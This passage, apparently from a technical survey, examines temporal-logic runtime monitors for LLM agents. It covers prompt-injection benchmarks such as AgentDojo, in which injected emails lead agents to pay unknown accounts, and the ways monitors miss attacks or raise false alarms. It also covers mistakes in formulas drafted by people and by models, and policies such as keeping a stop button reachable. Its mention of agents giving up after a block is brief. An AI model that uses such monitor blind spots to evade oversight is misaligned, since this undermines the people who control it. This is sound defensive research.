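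### Why the approval condition had no effect

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contains an approval, so O approved is false at every position, and G(transfer → O approved) gives the same verdicts as G ¬transfer. The rule flags every transfer, as a keyword filter would.

In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve an action after the agent proposes it. None of the benchmark's 68 tools prompts the user for approval either. A better program for reading the logs wouldn't help, because they contain no approvals.

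STAC has an average of 2.61 user messages per run. A search of these messages found explicit permission in 39 of the 483 runs, but it came before the harmful call in only three. Kekatos and colleagues then searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the user's consent before changes. These runs averaged 7.08 user messages, and 52.5% contained explicit permission before a call that changed data. Agent traces can therefore contain approvals if the user takes part in the conversation. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would detect.

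Classifying tools by name also caused some calls to be mistaken for approvals. The list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "Slack", so 595 calls to tools such as *invite_user_to_slack* counted as approvals and disabled the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this error raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. In a later check, the program's classification matched a person's for 47 of 54 tools. Other reasonable classifications detected between 69.0% and 79.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and flagged 26.0% to 43.9% of benign runs.

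### Rules that depend on the payee or recipient

Two banking runs can contain the same calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the benign run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can distinguish them by allowing transfers only to known payees:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

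Here, *known_payee(p)* is true when account data lists p as the sender or recipient of a payment. A similar rule for emails allows only recipients who have appeared in contact data, such as the participants in a calendar event. The table compares each of these rules with the generic rule for the same type of action. The banking figures differ from those above because they cover only the payment rule instead of all five rules.

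| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace, any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule flagged 6 of 25 benign banking runs, while the generic rule flagged 11. With so few runs, the true rate for the payee rule could be anywhere from 11.5% to 43.4%, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled benign runs from many models and defences. Of 700 banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the generic rule had flagged, which lowered the share flagged by about 11 percentage points. Of 1,376 workspace runs, the recipient rule cleared 37, which lowered the share by about 3 points. These reductions are more informative than the absence of newly flagged runs, which the paper emphasises, because the new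 rules flag only actions that the generic rules also flag.

Some legitimate payments go to new payees, so history alone can't justify every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues propose requiring the user's explicit confirmation for a new payee, tied to the exact payee and amount. AgentDojo can't test this because its runs contain no approvals.

### Rules that depend on the clock

None of the three attack benchmarks records real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits:

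| Rule | Log, with times in hours | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| An export needs consent within the past 24 hours | consent at 0, export at 12, export at 48, consent at 50, export at 60 | export at 48 |
| At most two actions on a device within 6 hours | actions at 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40 | action at 5 |
| A command needs authorisation within the past 8 hours | authorisation at 0, command at 6, command at 40, authorisation at 44, command at 48 | command at 40 |

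MonPoly gave the expected verdicts. It also found all six violations in a 20-event log of a smart building. In one, the compressor started four hours after someone opened a damper, but the rule allowed only three.

The researchers also generated 1,400 test traces, and MonPoly classified all of them correctly. Since they wrote the traces to match the rules, the result confirms that the operators work as intended but doesn't show how often the rules would catch real attacks.

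### What a trace should record

To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| timestamp | time limits |
| actor, tool, action | rules about who did what |
| object, recipient | approvals for one folder or payee |
| approval_id | linking an action to a particular approval |
| session_id | distinguishing earlier sessions from the current one |
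| state_before, state_after | rules about stored values, such as immutability |
| source, trust_domain | rules about where information came from |

The three attack benchmarks record the tool and action, and some runs also identify the object or recipient. In AgentDojo, 36.4% of runs identify the object and 38.8% identify the recipient. The list has no separate field for amounts, so a rule that ties an approval to an exact payment would need to get the amount elsewhere, for example from the approval record. The *approval_id* field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything.

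A rule is only as trustworthy as the history it reads, which is why the fields include the source of the information.

Errors can also occur between the agent and the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026), Ferguson, Logan and Standefer study which rules a monitor can still check reliably if events are lost, repeated, reordered or corrupted. For the 24-hour rule, a lost approval causes a false alarm, and a lost deletion can hide a violation. If an approval and a deletion arrive in the wrong order, the monitor can make either error. A repeated approval with the same timestamp causes no error. In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu present a monitoring method for systems whose messages can arrive late or not at all.

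### Flagging a recorded call and stopping a live one

All these detection rates come from recorded runs, so no rule stopped an attack. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule reported a violation before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. Kekatos and colleagues treat the early reports as chances to prevent the attack. But the generic rules flag every payment and email, so an early report may concern a legitimate part of the user's task, and blocking that call might not stop the attack.

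The 29.3% of benign runs with violations would not necessarily fail in practice. A live agent could ask the user for approval and continue, or it could give up after a block, as some agents did in ContrAgent's healthcare tests. Measuring either effect requires running the agent again with the monitor in place.

MonPoly is fast enough for this. On the short STAC log, it processed at least 52,000 events per second and used at most 14 MB of memory. Kekatos and colleagues mention one system, Maris, that calls MonPoly while agents run, but the evaluation of Maris covered only three applications with 20 synthetic queries each.

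## How formulas come to differ from the rule that was meant

Suppose a company tells its agent, "The agent must get approval before deleting files." Writing this as a formula requires several decisions that the sentence leaves open. Let *delete* be true where the agent deletes a file, and *approved* where a supervisor agrees to a deletion. The basic precedence rule, G(delete → O approved), corresponds to the most lenient answer to every question in the table. The second column gives the stricter alternatives, which all reuse formulas from earlier policies with new propositions.

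| Open question | Formula for the stricter answer |
|---|---|
| Must the agent carry out an approved deletion? | add G(approved → F delete) |
| Does each deletion need a new approval? | (¬delete W approved) ∧ G(delete → WX(¬delete W approved)) |
| Does an approval cover only one particular file? | G ∀o (delete(o) → O approved(o)) |
| Does an approval expire after 24 hours? | G(delete → O[0,24] approved) |
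| Can the supervisor withdraw an approval? | G(delete → (¬withdrawn S approved)) |

Five yes-or-no questions give 32 possible readings, and the company may have thought about only one or two of them. A drafter can therefore choose a reading the company didn't intend, or choose the right reading and then write a formula that means something else.

### Errors people make

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people understand LTL. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody pointed it out. The team first tested 90 students to find questions that tend to cause errors, then tested three more groups. One of these groups was 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, 22 of whom worked in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to verify programs. The students all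 came from the same applied-logic course at a US university, in different years.

The participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. They also judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with three lights.

| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
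| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

In each group, participants made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them, and drafting a policy requires writing them. They had no tool to show which traces their formulas accepted, so a drafter with such a tool might do better.

The most common writing error was a missing G. Without it, the approval rule becomes delete → O approved, which restricts only position 1. An agent that starts by listing the files can then delete all of them without approval.

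Some participants added an operator that didn't belong, as in (G red) U ¬red. This formula is true whenever the red light is off at the first position, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. If the second half of an "until" formula is true immediately, the first half doesn't have to be true.

When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven interviewed students mistakenly treated U as W, but only two researchers did. A drafter with the same misunderstanding would write ¬delete U approved and unintentionally require an approval in every run.

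Some wrong answers came from the wording of the question. "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off first. "Get approval" is ambiguous in a similar way. If a supervisor gave permission last week, the agent may already have approval, but the trace of today's run doesn't contain that permission.

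Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found in later surveys that experts also make mistakes with formulas over finite traces (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*).

Ready-made patterns can prevent some of these errors. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) asked 149 bachelor's students and 66 master's students at the University of Vienna to formalise compliance rules. The study compared LTL, the pattern catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues, and EPL, a query language for event streams. Overall, students were most often correct with the patterns, although the more advanced students seemed to do equally well with EPL.

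The paper contains an example of the "until" problem. It gives ¬activity_2 U activity_1 as the correct formula for "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". By the paper's own definition of U, this formula rejects a run with neither activity, which the sentence allows. A drafter who uses the precedence pattern gets W and doesn't have to choose between U and W, but the pattern doesn't determine whether an approval expires or which files it covers.

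### Errors language models make

Language models can also draft the rules. In one benchmark cited in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. The models were translating into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so the figures may not apply to LTL. The survey also gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. Dantas and colleagues note that a syntax check can create false confidence, because a translation can be valid syntax and still have the wrong meaning. This problem is relevant to any formal language, including LTL.

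Kamath and colleagues tested translation by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules for the retail shop, then running an agent based on Qwen3-8B under those rules. The agent conformed to the policy in 100% of runs and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. The two sets of rules differed because Claude tended to add checks that other tools' rules already covered.

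This is good evidence that the generated rules prevent common violations, since the same agent conformed in only 23.5% of runs without a guardrail. But the test measures only the agent's behaviour, so two rules get the same score if they differ only on runs that never occur in the test. Kamath and colleagues tested the generated rules only on ordinary retail tasks, where customers have little reason to ask for something forbidden. If the model had left out a restriction that only a dishonest customer would run into, the test might not have revealed it.

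### Correct operators, wrong tool calls

A formula can have the right operators and still fail because its propositions test for the wrong calls. As with the refund sent from the command line, a *delete* proposition that checks only the tool's name misses an agent that overwrites a file with an empty one. A proposition can also match calls it shouldn't. In the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, a search for "ack" counted Slack calls as approvals because "Slack" contains those letters.

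A translation test that compares only formulas can't detect either error. A drafter needs to check the operators and the propositions separately. Sequences of true and false propositions are enough to check the operators, but checking the propositions requires real tool calls and their results.

In MENTOR, the shield from the travel-booking example, each proposition has a name, a tool and a condition on the call. Anand and colleagues describe two rules of this language that could easily catch a drafter out:

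- If the drafter leaves out the condition, MENTOR treats it as true, so every call of that tool makes the proposition true.
- The name *approved(o)* doesn't limit the proposition to approvals of o. The condition has to compare the file in the call with o. Otherwise, an approval for one file could count for another, even though the formula appears to forbid this.

Tests on text need similar care. MENTOR's language has a *contains* function that checks whether one string appears inside another, ignoring capitalisation. If *approved* tests whether the supervisor's reply contains "approved", it is also true for the reply "not approved".

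A drafter can look for missing calls by checking whether each tool on the agent's list could delete a file. A command-line tool could, so the condition has to examine the command.

### How MENTOR's translation loop works

Anand and colleagues use three language-model agents to turn a manual into formal rules:

1. The translator reads the manual and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the formulas, the propositions and the limits on arguments.
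2. The evaluator uses the manual to write test traces, including the tools' results, and labels each trace compliant or non-compliant.
3. An ordinary program evaluates the rules on these traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the rules or contests the label. To contest a label, it must give an explanation based on the manual, which the evaluator reviews.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and uses the manual to settle any remaining disagreements.

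The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Each rule also links to its source sentence in the manual, which makes the rule easier for a person to review.

Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence for the rules but doesn't prove them correct. One reason is that the translator and the evaluator may misread the manual in the same way. If both assume that one approval covers all files, the evaluator will label as compliant a trace in which the agent gets approval for one file and deletes another. The formula accepts that trace too, so the program finds no disagreement.

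Even with perfect labels, a finite set of traces can't establish what a formula means. Suppose the longest test trace has ten calls. The formula

G(delete → O approved) ∨ X X X X X X X X X X true

agrees with the basic approval rule on every trace of up to ten calls, but it accepts every longer trace, whatever the agent deletes. No drafter would write this formula, but a missing G can go undetected for the same reason if the test traces are badly chosen.

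The results depended heavily on which model wrote the rules in the loop. The table shows, for each model, the share of tasks that agents with the prompt shield solved in all three runs.

| Agent and domain | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, operations | 38% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3, operations | 64% | 34% | 68% |
| Gemma 4, operations | 75% | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, retail | 28% | 25% | 9% |
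| Qwen3, retail | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, retail | 33% | 32% | 35% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the loop needs a strong model, but a model that writes good rules for one manual may write worse ones for another. GPT-5.5's rules gave the best results for all three agents on operations but by far the worst for Llama 3.1 on retail. Most of the other differences on retail are within the margin of error.

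The researchers also used the loop to write rules for AgentSpec and compared it with AgentSpec's own method, which gives a language model four or five of the benchmark's test cases as examples. Averaged over four domains and four agents, the agents solved 33% of tasks in all five runs with the loop's rules and 32% with the rules written from examples. The loop needs none of the benchmark's test cases, but its rules were not clearly better.

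In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a change to the rules when feedback from deployment shows that the guardrail made a mistake. A program rejects the change if a rule is malformed or if two rules could give opposite decisions on the same event. It also checks whether the change would reverse earlier correct decisions. Each rule applies to a single event, described by fields such as the recipient and the authorisation, so a rule can take account of an earlier approval only if the authorisation field already records it.

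Nguyen and colleagues point out that these structural checks don't ensure that a rule will work on future events. VEPA therefore lets a rule affect decisions only after enough feedback supports it, and deactivates the rule if later feedback contradicts it. This reduces the harm from a badly drafted rule, but it also means that a correct new rule can't stop any deletions until it has enough support.

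### Testing a formula on short traces

A drafter can find many errors by writing down a few short traces and deciding which ones the policy should accept before checking which ones the formula accepts. In the table, a is an approval, d is a deletion and x is any other call. The second formula lacks a G, and the third has an extra one. The fourth has the same form as Czepa and colleagues' example of a formula with correct syntax but the wrong meaning.

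| Trace | Intended: G(d → O a) | d → O a | (G ¬d) U a | F a ∧ F d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a d | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| d | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| x d | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| x a d | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| d a | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| x | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The first two traces are the most obvious tests, and all four formulas pass them. The other traces expose the errors by putting an unrelated call first, reversing the order or leaving out both events.

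A program can also check every short trace. With the three actions a, d and x, there are 39 traces of one to three calls. The formula with the missing G gives a different result from the intended rule on five of them: x d, x d a, x d d, x d x and x x d.

If two people or models draft the same rule separately, an equivalence test can compare the drafts on traces of any length. Two formulas A and B are equivalent if no trace satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A. A program can check this by building an automaton for each of these two formulas and looking for a path to an accepting state. Any such path gives a trace that satisfies one draft and violates the other.

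For example, one draft might be the basic approval rule, while the other requires a new approval for each deletion. The test would find the trace a d d. The company can then decide whether the agent may delete twice after one approval, without reading either formula. Even if the drafts are equivalent, they may share the same mistake.

A vacuity test checks whether part of a formula affects the verdict. For the approval rule, the program replaces O approved with "false" and re-evaluates the formula on a compliant run, such as x a d. The correct rule becomes G(delete → false), which rejects the run, so the approval condition affects the verdict. The draft without G becomes delete → false, which still accepts the run because position 1 is not a deletion. If the approval condition has no effect even in a run with an approved deletion, the drafter should suspect an error.

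But Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such a test and still be wrong. One of their questions asked for a formula that requires the red light to be on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red). Participants apparently expected F to refer to the first state with a red light, but it can refer to any state with a red light. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake.

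Suppose a drafter uses the same form for "the agent deletes exactly one file": F(delete ∧ X G ¬delete). The following checks expose two errors:

1. The trace x d x has one deletion, and the formula correctly accepts it.
2. The trace x d also has one deletion, but the formula rejects it because X requires another call after the deletion. The drafter replaces X with WX.
3. The new formula, F(delete ∧ WX G ¬delete), passes the vacuity test on x d. Replacing WX G ¬delete with "false" makes the formula false, so this part seems to matter.
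4. The trace d d has two deletions and should fail. But no deletion follows the second d, so the formula is true at that position and accepts the trace.
5. The drafter now replaces WX G ¬delete with "true", which leaves F delete, and runs an equivalence test. The two formulas are equivalent, because every finite trace with a deletion has a last deletion, and no other deletion follows it.

The draft therefore means "at least one deletion", however many files the agent deletes. A correct formula is

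F delete ∧ G(delete → WX G ¬delete).

The first part requires a deletion, and the second forbids a second deletion, in the same form as the earlier rule against a second refund. This formula accepts the traces x d and x d x but rejects the traces x and d d.

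## Policies that no LTL formula can state

The drafts for "the agent deletes exactly one file" were wrong, but a correct formula existed. For some policies there is none. De Giacomo and Vardi bring together the results that show what LTLf can express. It covers exactly the rules that first-order logic can state when its variables stand for positions in the trace. The approval rule, for example, becomes

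∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ approved(y))).

These variables stand only for positions, unlike the variables for folders and payees in MFOTL.

LTLf can state the same policies as star-free regular expressions. An ordinary regular expression can join pieces of a trace in sequence, offer a choice between pieces, or repeat a piece any number of times with a star. Star-free expressions replace the star with an operator that means "every trace that doesn't match". "No refund anywhere" can be written without a star as every trace that doesn't match "anything, a refund, anything". The comparison by De Giacomo et al. showed that past operators don't let LTLf state any more policies.

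If no LTL formula can state a policy, the cause may be the logic, the propositions or the fact that a monitor observes only one run. The policy's drafter needs to know which, because a stronger logic doesn't help if the trace lacks the necessary information.

### Every second call is an audit

Suppose the calls at positions 2, 4, 6 and so on must be audits, and the other calls may be anything, including more audits. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that LTL can't express rules of this kind. He gives the example of a program that must check a condition every n steps.

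Strict alternation looks similar, but LTLf can express it:

¬audit ∧ G(audit → WX ¬audit) ∧ G(¬audit → WX audit).

In the table, a is an audit and x is any other call.

| Trace | Strict alternation | Every second call an audit |
|---|---|---|
| x a x a | accepts | accepts |
| x a a a | rejects | accepts |
| a a a a | rejects | accepts |
| a a a x | rejects | rejects |

Under strict alternation, each call determines what kind of call must come next. This is not true of the audit policy, because it is impossible to tell from a long series of audits whether the next position is odd or even.

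Wolper's proof is about infinite sequences, but the argument also works for finite runs. Take runs that consist of some number of audits followed by one other call. After 100 audits, the other call is at position 101 and the run complies. After 101 audits, it is at position 102 and the run violates the policy. But a formula with n next operators gives the same verdict on all such runs with more than n audits:

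1. A proposition outside any temporal operator tests only position 1, which is always an audit.
2. "And", "or" and "not" combine verdicts that already agree, so the results agree too.
3. X moves the test one position forward. This uses up one audit and one of the next operators, so enough audits remain.
4. U tests its two halves at one position after another. Each half has the same value at every position where more than n audits remain. An extra audit only adds another such position, which doesn't change the result.

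LTL's other future operators are abbreviations built from next and until. A formula with 50 next operators can't distinguish a run of 100 audits from a run of 101, and a formula with more next operators has the same limit on longer runs.

LDLf, the extension of LTLf with regular expressions, can express the policy:

[true; (true; true)*] audit.

The brackets mean "after every stretch of the trace that matches this expression". Each *true* is one step, so the expression matches any odd number of steps, which lead from position 1 to positions 2, 4, 6 and so on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that testing satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so the extra expressive power does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. The monitoring method of De Giacomo and colleagues also accepts LDLf.

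This limit lies in the logic, since a monitor for the audit policy needs only three states, for "odd position next", "even position next" and "broken". A drafter who has to use LTLf can have the trace-building program number the calls and mark the even-numbered ones with a proposition *even*. The rule is then G(even → audit). Wolper also considered letting the formula introduce such a helper proposition itself, but testing satisfiability in that language can take more time than any fixed tower of exponentials.

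### Refunds may never outnumber approvals

Some shops let approvals accumulate, so two approvals allow two refunds at any later time. At every position, the number of refunds so far must not exceed the number of approvals so far. Neither LTLf nor LDLf can express this rule.

The obstacle, as with written findings of any length, is that the automaton for a formula has a fixed number of states. If it has 100 states, two of the 101 runs that consist of 0 to 100 approvals must end in the same state. If these are the runs with 3 and 7 approvals, the automaton can't distinguish them once seven refunds are added to each. It must accept both or reject both, although the policy allows seven refunds after seven approvals but not after three.

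With a fixed maximum, LTLf is enough. Let Y φ ("previous") be true if φ was true one position earlier. We can then define "at least one", "at least two" and so on:

- A₁ = O approved, and A₂ = O(approved ∧ Y A₁)
- R₁ = O refund, R₂ = O(refund ∧ Y R₁), and R₃ = O(refund ∧ Y R₂)

If the shop allows at most two refunds per run, the rule is

G(R₁ → A₁) ∧ G(R₂ → A₂) ∧ G ¬R₃.

In the table, a is an approval and b is a refund. The second column shows the earlier rule that every refund needs a new approval.

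| Trace | Fresh approval for each refund | Accumulating, at most two refunds | Accumulating, no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b a b | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| a a b b | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| a b b a | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| a a a b b b | rejects | rejects | accepts |

For a maximum of 100 refunds, the formula written out in full mentions an approval or a refund 10,201 times.

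The unlimited policy is easy to enforce even though no LTL formula can state it. A monitor can keep a count of unused approvals and block a refund when the count is zero. If the monitor compares refunds with approvals and supplies the result as a proposition, the rule is G(refunds ≤ approvals). Logics with arithmetic, such as MonPoly's language, which supports sums, can express the counting in the rule itself.

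The shop can also avoid counting by giving each approval its own number and requiring each refund to quote it:

∀x [(¬refund(x) W approved(x)) ∧ G(refund(x) → WX G ¬refund(x))].

Every refund then uses up a different approval, so there can't be more refunds than approvals. This version also records which approval justified which refund, which most shops would probably want anyway.

### A human could always still stop the agent

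A policy might require that a human be able to stop the agent whenever it is working. The formula F stopped does not express this, because it requires a stop in every run, and in most runs nobody will need to stop the agent. The policy is about what could happen next, including continuations that never take place.

No LTL formula can express the policy that a supervisor must always be able to stop the agent. In one system, a supervisor can press a stop button after any step. A second system is the same except that someone has disconnected the button, so the agent always works until it finishes. Every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, one in which nobody pressed the button. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its possible runs do, so any formula true of the first system is also true of the second, although only the first complies with the policy.

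Computation tree logic (CTL), the language of the earlier rule that made the ERROR state permanent, can express the policy:

AG(working → EF stopped).

A again means "on every path", and E means "on at least one path". From every state in which the agent is working, some continuation must lead to a stop. Leslie Lamport proved that his linear-time logic has no equivalent for this kind of requirement, that a state can still be reached from everywhere. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) extends his result to more realistic models of programs. Branching logics also have gaps. Lamport's version, for example, can't express F G p over infinite runs. Emerson and Halpern therefore define CTL*, which allows A and E in front of any LTL formula.

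The CTL formula is satisfied if the agent could obey the stop command, even if it could also ignore it. To require that the human can stop the agent whatever the agent does, a drafter needs a logic that can express strategies, such as alternating-time temporal logic.

A stronger logic such as CTL isn't enough for a monitor, because one run doesn't contain the alternatives. Checking the CTL formula requires a model of the whole system. De Giacomo and Vardi make a similar point about planning, where LTLf can require that an action happens only when its precondition is true, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true.

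A monitor can still collect evidence that the agent can be stopped. If a program tests the stop channel before each call, the trace can record whether the channel responded, and the rule G stop_channel_responds requires that it did every time. But a channel that responds to a test might fail to stop the agent, so the company should also run drills in which someone presses the stop button.

### Answers that must not depend on a secret

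A shop's agent knows whether a sale will start next week, and the shop wants to keep this secret. A customer asks whether to buy a coat now. The table lists four possible runs:

| Run | Sale next week? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | "Buy now" |
| 2 | no | "Buy now" |
| 3 | yes | "Wait" |
| 4 | no | "Wait" |

This policy is a case of noninterference. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) defines noninterference as a relation between runs. If two runs have the same input except possibly for secrets, an observer must see the same thing in both.

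An agent with only runs 1 and 2 always answers "Buy now", and an agent with only runs 3 and 4 always answers "Wait". Both comply with the policy. An agent with all four runs violates it, because runs 2 and 3 contain the same question with different secrets and different answers. But any LTL formula that is true of every run of the first two agents is also true of every run of the combined agent, so no LTL formula can be equivalent to the policy.

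Policies that compare runs are called hyperproperties. *HyperLTL* is an extension of LTL from Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*. It has variables for whole runs, so we can write the policy as

∀π ∀π′ (G(question_π = question_π′) → G(answer_π = answer_π′)).

This is too strict for many language models, which choose their words partly at random. The combined agent might pick its answer by tossing a coin, in which case the answer reveals nothing about the sale. Generalised noninterference allows this. As *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) explains, for any two runs there must be a third with the secret of one and the output of the other:

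∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃ G(secret_π₃ = secret_π₁ ∧ answer_π₃ = answer_π₂).

The agent with all four runs satisfies this formula if the question is always the same. If we remove runs 2 and 3, the answer reveals the secret completely. As with the stop button, removing possible runs makes a compliant system violate the policy.

Generalised noninterference does not account for how often each run occurs. If the agent answers "Wait" in 95% of runs before a sale and in 5% of other runs, all four combinations of answer and sale status are possible, so the formula is true. The answer is still strong evidence of whether a sale is coming.

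Other policies also depend on a set of runs. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) mentions average response time, which no single run determines. HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), epistemic temporal logic can express some requirements about what an observer knows that HyperLTL cannot, and HyperLTL can express some requirements that epistemic temporal logic cannot.

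The main obstacle is observing only a single run. A tester can get around this by running two copies of the agent side by side, with the same question but different secrets, and recording both in one trace. An ordinary LTL formula about that trace can then state the strict policy. If the agent has no randomness, different answers prove that it leaks the secret, though matching answers don't prove that it keeps the secret.

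### Several agents and one log

When several agents work at the same time, a complete log of their calls can still omit what each agent knew. Suppose a supervisor approves agent A's request to read a medical record, and agent B then reads the record without knowing of the approval. The log contains *approved* and then *read*, so it satisfies ¬read W approved. The log would be the same if A had told B about the approval.

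A single sequence can also impose an order on concurrent events. Suppose A reads a secret file while B sends an unrelated email. If the rule forbids emails after the file has been read, the verdict depends on which event entered the log first.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, therefore replace the linear history with a dependency graph. Their system, PCAS, draws an arrow from one event to another if the later event may depend on the earlier one. Its policies are in a language derived from Datalog, in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The revised version of the paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), renames the system FORGE and gives an example about emails. In slightly simplified form, its rules are:

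- Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
- Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
- Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The second rule is recursive, so it follows the arrows through any number of steps. Similar rules pass on the label *HasSecret*. In the example, an agent reads an untrusted document from a vendor and a sensitive file, then tries to email someone outside the company. Both labels reach the email, and FORGE blocks it.

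### What the dependency graph achieved

Palumbo and colleagues report that PCAS raised average policy compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93% with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents another system for authorising agents' actions, gives the same figures and adds that no run under PCAS violated the policy. Compliance would then normally be 100%, so the 93% probably counts only runs in which the agent also completed the task.

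The revised paper reports task success instead. With FORGE, average success on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs in which FORGE blocked at least one call, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. Each conversation had only one customer-service agent, so these tests are evidence that enforcement helps, but not that a dependency graph is better than a linear trace.

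A more relevant test used five cooperating agents to look for links between drugs and health problems. Each session needed its own approval before requesting drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE. With it, they made none and still gave the correct answer every time, though the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. Palumbo and colleagues didn't compare FORGE with a monitor that reads a linear trace, so it's unclear how many of the 40 requests such a monitor would have missed.

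Following dependencies can also block a lot of legitimate work. In the AgentDojo tests, every agent used GPT-4o and got a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Block important calls after any untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check where each call's target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

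### Recording dependencies as propositions

A defender of LTL can reply that a program could record these dependencies in the trace. Let *approval_upstream* be true at a call if the graph has a path from an approval to that call. The rule for the medical record is then G(read → approval_upstream), which rejects B's uninformed request. On this view, the limit comes from the original trace's propositions, which didn't record the dependencies.

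The reply is correct about enforcement, but part of the policy would then be in code, as with AgentSpec's custom conditions. The recursive Datalog rule keeps that part visible. First-order logic can't in general express "connected by any number of arrows", so adding variables to LTL doesn't solve the problem either.

For one agent working through one conversation, the graph probably adds little. FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on every message in the history it received, which usually includes everything earlier in the run. Some of FORGE's policies also have a familiar shape. One lets a coding agent publish its changes only if security scans have covered all recent edits. If each scan covers all the code, this is

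G(push → (¬edit S scan)),

the same form as the rule for a login that lapses at logout.

An arrow in the graph also doesn't show that an approval was for this record, so a drafter still has to bind the approval to the patient's data. Palumbo and colleagues note that Datalog has no built-in notion of time or uncertainty, and they suggest adding operators like those of MFOTL.

### Permissions, waivers and priorities

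Company policies also contain permissions, exceptions and rules about which rule takes precedence. Suppose two company handbooks differ only in that one allows the agent to read the staff calendar and the other doesn't mention the calendar. If neither forbids reading it, the same traces comply with both handbooks, so the same LTL formula fits both.

The difference appears when both companies add a ban on reading personal data. In the company without the explicit permission, the ban covers the calendar. In the other, the ban contradicts the permission, and someone has to decide which takes priority. An LTL formula can't represent this difference because it only separates compliant traces from the rest.

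The effect of a waiver is easier to express. Suppose an agent that installs software must notify the security officer, unless a manager waives this duty before or after the installation:

G(install → (O waived ∨ F(notice ∨ waived))).

The drafter has to write the exception into each duty that a manager can waive. In this version, one waiver also covers all later installations, which the company may not want.

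Priorities can also become part of a formula. Consider a ban on sending data outside the company, G ¬send, and a duty to report any breach to the regulator, G(breach → F report). A report is also a way of sending data, so after a breach no run can comply with both. If the duty has priority, the drafter can replace the ban with

G(send → (report ∧ O breach)).

This works as long as the drafter knows all the rules and their order of priority in advance. If either changes, someone has to work out the combined formula again.

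Deontic logic is the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory. Policy languages based on it treat permissions, bans, duties and waivers as separate kinds of statement, with further rules to settle conflicts. LTL lacks these distinctions, which affects maintaining a policy more than enforcing it. Once the people who maintain the policy have settled all the conflicts, an LTL monitor can often enforce the result.

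### Limits on probability

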